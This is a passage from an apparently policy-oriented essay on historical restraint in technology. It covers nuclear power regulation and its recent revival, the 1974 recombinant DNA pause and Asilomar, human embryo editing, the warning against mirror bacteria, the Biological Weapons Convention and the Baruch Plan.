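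High interest rates and weak demand explain the lack of orders better than they explain the cost of building. Lang's figures leave out interest, but utilities have to pay it, and they pay more when construction takes longer. Growth in energy use also slowed in the 1970s, so utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind. In 1973 the US government expected reactors to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. That was lower than its previous forecast, and the actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Cheap gas came much later, so it helps explain why few companies wanted new reactors after 2010, but not why they stopped ordering them in the 1970s.

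South Korea is the best evidence that expensive reactors were avoidable. Its reactor costs have fallen by 33% with each doubling since 1972. However, Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that there are few independently checked figures from South Korea, which also weakens AI Impacts' estimate of the American loss.

Multiplying the Breakthrough Institute's two jumps gives an increase of about 3.5 times. Other causes account for some of that, and some rules took effect between the jumps, but it is a more defensible estimate of regulation's effect than nine or ten times. Even a threefold increase would have been enough to deter utilities.

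### The case for strict rules

Greater safety might have justified the higher costs. The Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, concedes that some rules came from accidents, such as a 1975 fire in a cable room at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It says nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost.

In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that nuclear power is safe because it is strictly regulated, so its good record is no reason to relax the rules. At Three Mile Island, small equipment failures and poorly trained operators led to a partial meltdown, and the containment building limited the release of radiation. Four years earlier, a government-sponsored study had listed that kind of accident among the most likely, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had moved away from the study's methods.

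Part of the dispute concerns very small doses of radiation. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. Under this model, a tiny dose to millions of people can be as harmful in total as a large dose to a few. LNT is the basis for a rule known as ALARA, which requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even when it is already below the legal limit.

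Critics of LNT point out that evidence of harm below about 100 millisieverts is weak, and that cells can repair damaged DNA. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that other research suggests low doses are more dangerous than LNT predicts, and that no rival model is supported by good human data. The main international scientific bodies have repeatedly kept LNT for these reasons.

The Three Mile Island accident exposed about 2 million people to an average of 2 millirem each, or 4,000 person-rem in total. A recent NRC proposal gives $5,200 as an example of a reasonable amount to spend to prevent each person-rem. At that rate, preventing the public's entire exposure would have been worth $21 million, less than 1% of the cost of a typical reactor in 1987. The new rules can therefore have been worthwhile only if they prevented much worse accidents. Regulators intended them to do so, but such accidents are so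 rare that it is hard to show how many the rules prevented.

LNT also influences how officials respond to an accident. Most of the nuclear deaths in AI Impacts' calculation came from the evacuation around Fukushima. If low doses are less harmful than LNT predicts, a smaller evacuation might have saved lives.

### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Governments had begun to change their minds before the recent growth in demand from data centres. At a climate summit in 2023, 33 countries pledged to triple nuclear power by 2050. That would mean going from about 440 reactors to about 1,300, according to *Non-Economic Matters Involved in Future Nuclear Deployment* (Deutch, 2026). In May 2025 Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law, and a month later the World Bank agreed to finance reactors again after refusing for decades.

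Policy has changed most abruptly in the United States. President Trump wants to quadruple nuclear output because data centres and AI need so much electricity, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). In May 2025 he ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk (LNT) and the rule that exposure be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which he said lacked a sound scientific basis. He set a goal of ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

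The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposal to keep LNT but drop ALARA. Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026) reports that the agency still considers LNT the most appropriate model and found no alternative ready for use. Its support for LNT is more convincing because the president had pressed it to reach the opposite conclusion. The agency said it was dropping ALARA because operators had come to read it as "as low as possible", which cost a great deal for little benefit. The dose limit for workers would stay at 5 rem a year, with training required above 0.1 rem and individual monitoring above 0.5. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the agency of giving in to political pressure.

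A second proposal, to overhaul reactor licensing, matters more for construction than the end of ALARA. The NRC calls the licensing changes the most significant in years, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The agency's chairman does not expect ending ALARA to change much at existing large plants, though he thinks it could help companies design smaller reactors faster.

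Technology companies have become important customers for nuclear power. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is restarting, and Google and Amazon have made agreements with companies developing small reactors. Unlike a utility, a company that needs electricity for its data centres keeps much of the benefit, so it has a stronger reason to pay for a reactor and to lobby for looser rules.

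American rules restricting nuclear power have proved easy to loosen now that powerful buyers value it more, but building reactors takes much longer than changing rules. Guerra and Khlaaf note that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. A presidential order to the NRC to change its rules cannot restore the skills that builders lost over several decades.

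Earlier revivals of nuclear power failed after governments or companies had committed to them. The Fukushima accident ended Italy's, and rising costs ended the V.C. Summer project in 2017, after its owners had spent $9 billion. Another serious accident or a few more projects like V.C. Summer could stop the current revival too.

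## Gene splicing, embryo editing and mirror bacteria: three decisions by biologists

Voters, governments and utilities decided the future of nuclear power, but in three cases from biology, scientists called for restraint. They paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and since 2015 many have asked everyone not to make babies from edited embryos. In 2024 a group of scientists advised against ever building mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

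### The halt of 1974

Gene splicing joins DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. If researchers put this DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides and may also make the protein the DNA encodes. Drug makers use such bacteria to produce insulin.

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned one of the first such experiments in 1971. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching her on a summer course, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene. He called Berg, who at first saw no real danger but, after consulting colleagues, agreed to postpone the experiment.

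Mertz dropped the project, but other researchers went ahead. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how another of Berg's students cloned animal genes in bacteria two years later with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Cohen and Boyer later secured the patents on the basic method. Mertz lost much of the credit because her laboratory held back, and its restraint made little difference to anyone's safety.

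Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, and the audience voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. In July they published a letter with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in other cells. *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017) reproduces the letter, in which they acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and might be holding up worthwhile science. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

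### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 60 of them came from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

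They disagreed sharply, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the official who later oversaw the rules. Watson now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that a working group had proposed. Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, wrote a minority report on his own, asking for stricter conditions on work with animal viruses. On the third evening, lawyers explained how the courts might treat a scientist whose experiment hurt somebody, which frightened many in the audience. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement, and the next day the meeting approved it with only four or five votes against.

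The scientists may have agreed less than the vote suggests. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording, and the organisers edited it again after the vote. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) also reports a historian's claim, based on what Cohen and Boyer said, that some scientists had been afraid to vote honestly. But the best-known dissenters wanted fewer restrictions, so a freer vote would probably have produced weaker rules.

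The statement replaced the pause with containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted it as interim rules the following day, and the agency issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers, and three levels of biological containment. The lowest biological level used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. The middle level required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and the highest required animal tests to confirm this.

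Neither kind of precaution was enough alone. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so if one in 100 million survived a spill, 10,000 would be left. The weakened strains were also hardier than their designers had believed. The guidelines continued to forbid experiments that seemed too dangerous whatever the precautions.

### Why almost nobody broke ranks

The pause lasted just over seven months, and no authority enforced it. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says scientists universally observed it. Baltimore says much the same, but adds "except in the USSR".

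It helped that the request was narrow and that a meeting to reconsider it was already planned. Molecular biologists could carry on with most other work in the meantime, but some researchers gave up experiments they cared about. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped work he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

The way scientists earn credit also discouraged cheating. Researchers gain little from a discovery they don't publish, and in 1974 publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation to a small field whose leaders had signed the letter. Those leaders included Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from carrying on. Many scientists also feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology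 risk* finds that this kind of restraint has been rare, but is more likely when the field is small, respected scientists support it and the government threatens to act.

After 1976 the NIH had a stronger means of enforcement because it funded most of the research and could withdraw its money. Sources disagree about why companies complied. Grace says they followed the guidelines voluntarily and more rigorously than universities did. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to make companies comply.

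Compliance became harder as the prospect of profit grew. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Early in 1977, a UCSF team racing to clone the insulin gene broke the guidelines by inserting the gene into a carrier that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, describes the breach as inadvertent. The team learned of its mistake on 1 March, destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was less safe than the first. In May the laboratory's directors announced their success at a press conference without mentioning the breach.

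### How the rules came to be relaxed

Opposition was growing outside the laboratories. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised debate on a total ban that would have covered Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The city imposed a temporary halt, lifted it early in 1977 and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, but none became law.

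The NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979, particularly for work with *E. coli*. By then researchers had done many gene-splicing experiments without harming anyone, and scientists at a 1977 meeting had dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain might become dangerous. Biologists later found that different species exchange DNA in nature too, so the new combinations were less unnatural than they had seemed. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments since then, with no documented harm to public health. He also believes commercial prospects did much to end political interest in a ban.

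American nuclear rules became stricter over the same years, while the NIH eased its rules within three years of issuing them. Baltimore says this happened because the guidelines were not law and because scientists judged when to change them. Those scientists would gain from looser rules, whereas a nuclear regulator who loosened rules could expect mostly blame.

This arrangement worked well because the technology was safe. If the dangers had been real but slow to appear, the same people might have relaxed the rules too early. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected at the time that the NIH could not properly regulate research it also funded. Pollack, whose phone call had started the debate, said he would probably have explained away his own concerns if they had threatened his work.

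### What the meeting left out

Critics of Asilomar complained that scientists had made a public decision among themselves. Berg chose the participants, almost all of whom were molecular biologists with a stake in the research. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the meeting an open letter saying that biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

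The organisers also excluded weapons and the genetic modification of humans from the agenda. Berg replies that those problems were still far off, and that the meeting had to deal with experiments scientists were about to do. His defence is reasonable for modifying humans, which took decades to become practical, but poor for weapons, because the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop them with the new methods. One of the meeting's working groups had warned about military uses and recommended banning them by treaty.

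Leaving these subjects out probably made agreement possible. Berg and Baltimore both think a similar meeting would fail on questions that are mainly moral, because experts have no special authority there and people's values conflict. An anniversary summit in February 2025 supports their view. Its participants considered a much wider range of subjects and issued separate appeals, each needing support from only 10% of them, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Inf'OGM (2025), a French website critical of genetic engineering, notes that the participants issued no joint statement.

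### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo, so the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. It differs from ordinary gene therapy, which changes only some cells in one patient.

Governments restricted heritable changes to human DNA long before anyone could make them reliably. Cook-Deegan compares three approaches from the 1990s. Germany made such changes a crime, and Britain barred its licensing authority from allowing them. In the United States, the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy said it would "not at present" consider proposals for them. The committee chose this wording over an outright ban so that it could change its mind if somebody found a good medical use.

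The issue became urgent when CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, spread through laboratories after 2012. In March 2015 one group of scientists, writing in *Nature*, asked researchers not to edit the DNA of human embryos even for laboratory research. That same month another group, which included Berg, Baltimore and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, wrote in *Science* to discourage any attempt to produce a child but supported research. The organisers of an international summit that December took a similar position to the second group, saying it would be irresponsible to go ahead with attempts to produce a child until the method was safe enough and society broadly agreed. Baltimore points out that the summit had proportionally fewer scientists and more representatives of the public than Asilomar.

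In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so editing exposed the twins to risks for very little medical benefit. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also found that he had forged ethics documents.

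Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, but their earlier appeals had not stopped him. He needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and willing parents, and he could keep the work secret until the children were born. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against going ahead, but none raised a public alarm. In 1971 a single telephone call had stopped Berg's experiment, because Berg cared what his colleagues thought and was willing to wait.

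The law has become stricter since then. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. A 2020 survey of policies in 106 countries found that 75 prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Australia are among those that prohibit it. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications to start such pregnancies, so no one can legally do so there. Congress must renew this restriction each year.

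The restraint came under new pressure in 2025, when at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million. In May that year, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies had called for a ten-year international moratorium. They also had a self-interested reason to favour restraint, because many of their members treat living patients and another scandal over edited babies could damage their field. In South Africa, participants in a national dialogue in November 2026 discussed whether heritable editing could ever become acceptable.

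Grace's 2022 list of slowed technologies includes the genetic modification of humans, which she thinks countries have hardly pursued even though it would make them more competitive. But countries have given up much less so far than she suggests. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing would help mainly the few who cannot produce an unaffected embryo. Parents might want editing more for traits such as intelligence, but these depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and nobody knows how to change enough of them safely.

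### Human cloning as a test of demand

Human cloning raises the same doubt. Sandberg attributes the success of the bans on it to low demand, and in the 1990s Cook-Deegan found it hard to imagine an urgent medical reason to clone anyone. Ethical objections do not seem to be enough by themselves, since they did not stop reproductive technologies that many people wanted.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, also faced strong moral objections. US regulations prohibited federal funding for IVF research unless a special board had reviewed the project, and after 1980 the board no longer existed. Private clinics continued the research anyway, funding it partly with patients' fees. A congressional agency concluded in 1988 that the government had mainly deprived itself of a way to influence the field.

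So-called three-person IVF is a more recent example. Doctors combine the parents' main DNA with a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit a disease of the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own. The United States prohibits it, while Britain has allowed it under licence since 2015. In November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of such techniques, described an investigation by the news site STAT that found clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients. Some clinics promote it for infertility in general, despite a lack of evidence that it helps.

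These cases suggest that low demand explains most of the restraint on human cloning. Safety matters too, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and few parents would accept such odds. Companies have improved the method and looked for customers for cloned pets, and ethical objections may have helped keep them from doing the same for humans. But cloning is poor evidence that moral objections alone can stop a technology people want.

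### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds DNA from right-handed components and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It could not evolve naturally, because all of these molecules would have to reverse at once.

Some researchers had hoped to build a mirror bacterium, out of curiosity and because mirror molecules might make longer-lasting drugs. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning against doing so in *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Building one had been a long-term goal for several of them. The group also included specialists in immunology, ecology and plant biology, and most of its members had initially doubted that the danger was serious. The Scientist's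 *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that enthusiasm faded when synthetic biologists began to discuss the idea with people in other fields.

Their main concern was that people, animals and plants might all fail to fight off a mirror bacterium, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and many other natural enemies of bacteria might not attack it either, so it could spread like an invasive species. Adamala and colleagues admitted that their analysis was uncertain, but could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

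They also rejected the Asilomar scientists' solution of containing the organisms and continuing the research. Laboratory accidents happen even at the highest level of containment, and once someone had built a safe version, others could remove its safeguards. Grace's report on Asilomar illustrates why this matters. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and better precautions halve the chance. If it causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

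The group therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. They wanted funders to refuse to support such work and governments to consider controls on a few of the steps leading to it. They did not want to restrict research on individual mirror molecules, or most research on building ordinary cells from scratch. Researchers can use mirror molecules to study how immune systems would respond to mirror bacteria, without making anything that could reproduce.

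The response has been encouraging so far, though most of it is voluntary. *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist, reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for work to create mirror life. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. They have set up a fund to organise discussions, and the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester have held meetings. At the fund's request, the US National Academies held a workshop on the science, risks and possible controls, and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Governments have moved more slowly. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is still collecting forecasts to help policymakers judge which regulations might work.

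Of the three decisions, this one was made furthest ahead of the technology, which Adamala and colleagues thought was at least a decade away. It is also the weakest example of resisting temptation, because they saw few benefits that scientists could not get in other ways, and a mirror bacterium would endanger whoever released it along with everyone else. Still, the decision shows that researchers can give up a goal because of an argument, without waiting for an accident.

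### Timing, demand and enforcement

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| When scientists called for restraint | About a year after the method worked | Three years before the first births | At least a decade before anyone could build one |
| Who could go ahead | A small but fast-growing field | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Very few laboratories, after large investments |
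| Demand | Very high | Low for preventing disease, possibly high for other traits | Low |
| Enforcement | Disapproval from colleagues, then loss of NIH funding | Criminal law in many countries | Mostly refusal by funders |
| Result | A partial halt of seven months, then rules that scientists soon relaxed | One known violation by 2025, and companies preparing to proceed | No known attempts |

Scientists gave up the least where they had the most to gain. They paused only part of recombinant DNA research, for a few months, and always intended to resume. They have been willing to renounce mirror bacteria indefinitely, but few had built careers on the idea and no company was waiting to sell the result. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published alongside the warning, describes the work as a minor subfield without much funding. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they give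 little reason to expect scientists to voluntarily give up something as valuable as gene splicing for decades.

Enforcement depends on how easily someone can work in secret. The 1974 pause needed no policing, because scientists had to publish an experiment to get credit for it. The need to publish did not deter He Jiankui, who expected fame and hid his work only until it was too late to stop. One determined team was enough to break a worldwide norm, and punishing someone like him with prison cannot reverse a birth. Mirror bacteria would take much longer to develop than an edited embryo and require more money and specialised materials, so funders and suppliers would have more chances to notice the work.

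When scientists act early, they have less evidence about the danger, but fewer people have a stake in continuing. Sandberg says the usual difficulty is that people rarely know about a technology while it is still easy to influence. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did know, but their recommendation leaves much of the underlying research free to continue. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. Bostrom argues that general progress can make a neglected technology easy, and this could happen with mirror bacteria. If building one eventually takes a small laboratory instead of a large programme, the decision will rest with people who never agreed to the warning.

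## Biological and nuclear weapons: restraint between rivals

The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria had no rival who would gain by continuing after they stopped. A state considering whether to give up a weapon often does have such a rival, and its decision depends on how much it would need the weapon if the rival kept one. If it has another way to deter the rival, it can stop without any agreement. If it thinks the weapon is indispensable, it will want proof that the rival has stopped too, and if nobody can check, it can sign a ban and secretly keep the weapon. During the Cold War, the United States gave up biological weapons on its own, while the Soviet Union signed a ban on them and violated it.

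### The American renunciation of 1969

By 1969 the United States had spent 25 years developing biological weapons, and the Vietnam War had increased public criticism of the programme. In April the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected more criticism. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered one in May, according to Wampler's introduction to the declassified documents, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, gave him studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use.

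The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarised the review in a secret paper that October. They described biological weapons as relatively unreliable and uncontrollable. If an enemy attacked with them, the United States would take so long to detect the attack and respond in kind that doing so would probably achieve nothing. In an all-out nuclear war, the weapons would probably be redundant. The staff saw a possible advantage in using incapacitating agents first against a poorly defended enemy that could not escalate, but no clear military use for lethal agents.

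The paper set out four options: keeping a full capability, keeping only weapons that incapacitate people, doing research for both attack and defence, or doing research for defence alone. The staff thought a full capability would do "unacceptable" political damage and that the next two options would do a lot. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, supported research for defence alone. This was also the only option that would let the United States support a treaty Britain had drafted to ban the weapons.

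President Nixon chose that option. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (25 November 1969), he said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

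Nixon did not make any of this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same, although American intelligence knew very little about Soviet biological weapons. The staff thought the Soviet Union might use them alongside nuclear weapons, but American biological weapons would have done little against such an attack.

Nixon's decision on chemical weapons came out of the same review. The staff reported general agreement that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in chemical warfare in Europe. Defence officials wanted to be able to respond in kind, partly so that Soviet troops would also have to fight in masks and protective clothing. Nixon renounced the first use of chemical weapons but kept the weapons themselves, which seemed useful against a rival. If moral revulsion had been his main motive, he would have had nearly as much reason to give up nerve gas as biological weapons.

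The evidence that the weapons had little use is therefore strong, especially since the staff were writing in secret and had no public to impress. However, Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the programme just as it had succeeded, so the weapons may have worked better than the staff implied. But even effective biological weapons might have been bad for the United States. The staff considered them relatively cheap and within reach of almost any industrial country, whereas few countries could afford a large nuclear arsenal. A nuclear superpower had good reason to discourage a cheap alternative, though the staff did not make this argument.

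Cost explains little of Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, because they were cheap. Moral objections mattered mostly because of their political effects. Nixon wanted credit as a peacemaker, and the day after his announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it. The political drawbacks in the staff's paper existed because other people found the weapons abhorrent. AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation includes restraint based on other people's worries, but the temptation here was small.

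### A treaty without inspections

Earlier arms-control talks had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975. According to a United Nations summary (2025), its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons or help anyone else acquire them, and to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful purposes.

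The convention has almost no means of checking whether members comply. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty does not require members to declare relevant facilities or admit inspectors, as Opinio Juris' *The Biological Weapons Convention at Fifty* (2025) explains. The United States could accept such a weak treaty because it had already decided it did not need biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did.

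The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the convention as it was beginning a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from the 1920s, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The programme became by far the largest and most sophisticated any country has run. A small directorate of the General Staff ran the military part, and much of the research took place in the institutes of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation.

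In 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk caused a deadly outbreak of anthrax, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Foreign governments had suspicions but no right to inspect the site. They learned much more from two senior scientists who defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, followed in 1992, according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. By the time Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for more than 14 years. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, later admitted that the military was responsible for the accident and promised in 1992 to end the programme, the Jamestown Foundation reports. Russia says it has no biological weapons, but Western officials still doubt that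 it complies with the treaty, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

Soviet motives are harder to establish than American ones. Wampler thinks Soviet officials suspected that the United States had never really stopped its own programme. They had some grounds for this. Nixon's order allowed research on offensive methods needed for defence, and in 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents in violation of the ban. This may have helped Soviet officials justify their programme, but it came too late to explain why they had expanded it. The suspicion shows why inspections might have been valuable to both sides, since neither could prove that its research was purely defensive.

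### What the convention achieved

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to disarm the country that most needed disarming, and AI Impacts concedes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that this weakens biological weapons as an example of restraint. The convention still had some effect. Zanders (2025) reports in *Marking 50 years of the Biological Weapons Convention* that it was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons, and that by March 2025 it had 188 members, with only nine states outside it. No country admits to having a biological weapons programme.

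The ban also limited what the Soviet Union could do with its weapons. A government cannot openly threaten an enemy with a weapon it denies having, so the secret arsenal was of little use as a deterrent. When the defectors exposed it, Yeltsin had to promise to end the treaty violation, because a violation was harder to defend than a lawful military programme would have been.

It is uncertain how much of the worldwide restraint is due to the treaty. Sandberg thinks a strong taboo and general political agreement have reduced the spread of biological weapons, at least for now, but most states probably also saw little use for them. The treaty most plausibly restrained countries that were mildly interested in the weapons, because they would have had to break a promise for a doubtful gain.

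Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed. In July 2001 the United States rejected a proposed monitoring system because the Bush administration doubted that the system could reliably catch violators and feared that it would expose defensive research and trade secrets. A working group of member states is now preparing recommendations on verification and other subjects for a conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had only five days of negotiation left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a system for reviewing new science but still disagreed sharply about controls on transferring biological materials and technology.

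### The Baruch Plan

The first plan to control nuclear weapons included more intrusive controls than any arms treaty since, but it would have required one side to stop while the other was ahead.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. A new authority would control the world's uranium and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

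The order of these steps mattered to the Soviet Union because it would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had its bombs. If the agreement then broke down, the Americans would have an arsenal and the Soviets would have lost years of work. Even if it held, American scientists would still know how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would not have made one. The Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before setting up any detailed controls. The Americans would then have given up their advantage without knowing whether a secret Soviet project was continuing. Neither side could accept the other's order, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

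Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the growing hostility of the early Cold War, concern for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. There is good evidence that the plan looked unfair to Moscow, but a fairer one might also have failed, because Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in 1945 and was unlikely to let foreign inspectors travel freely around the Soviet Union.

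Zaidi and Dafoe do not think the effort was naive. They argue that the shock of the bomb led powerful people between 1944 and 1951 to consider proposals that would normally have seemed extreme, including giving up the American monopoly. The attempt to stay ahead through secrecy also failed. Soviet spies got into the American bomb project, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to catch up.

### Nuclear programmes that states abandoned

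The two superpowers never gave up their nuclear weapons, but many other states decided not to build any. In Verfassungsblog, Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they abandoned. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different state, 22 to 29 of them, or roughly three quarters, did not lead to a lasting arsenal.

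This impressive fraction combines very different cases. Some governments only commissioned studies, while others built facilities, and one built bombs. A state that looked into nuclear weapons and found them too expensive showed little restraint by not building them. Sweden and South Africa are more informative because both could build the weapons and had identifiable reasons to want them.

Sweden lay close to the Soviet Union and, as a neutral country, belonged to no alliance. Its defence researchers began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the head of the armed forces publicly called for Sweden to acquire them. The governing Social Democrats were divided. The party's women's organisation led a campaign against the bomb, and the government repeatedly postponed a decision while allowing research to continue. By the mid-1960s the armed forces had lost interest, partly because the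 bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

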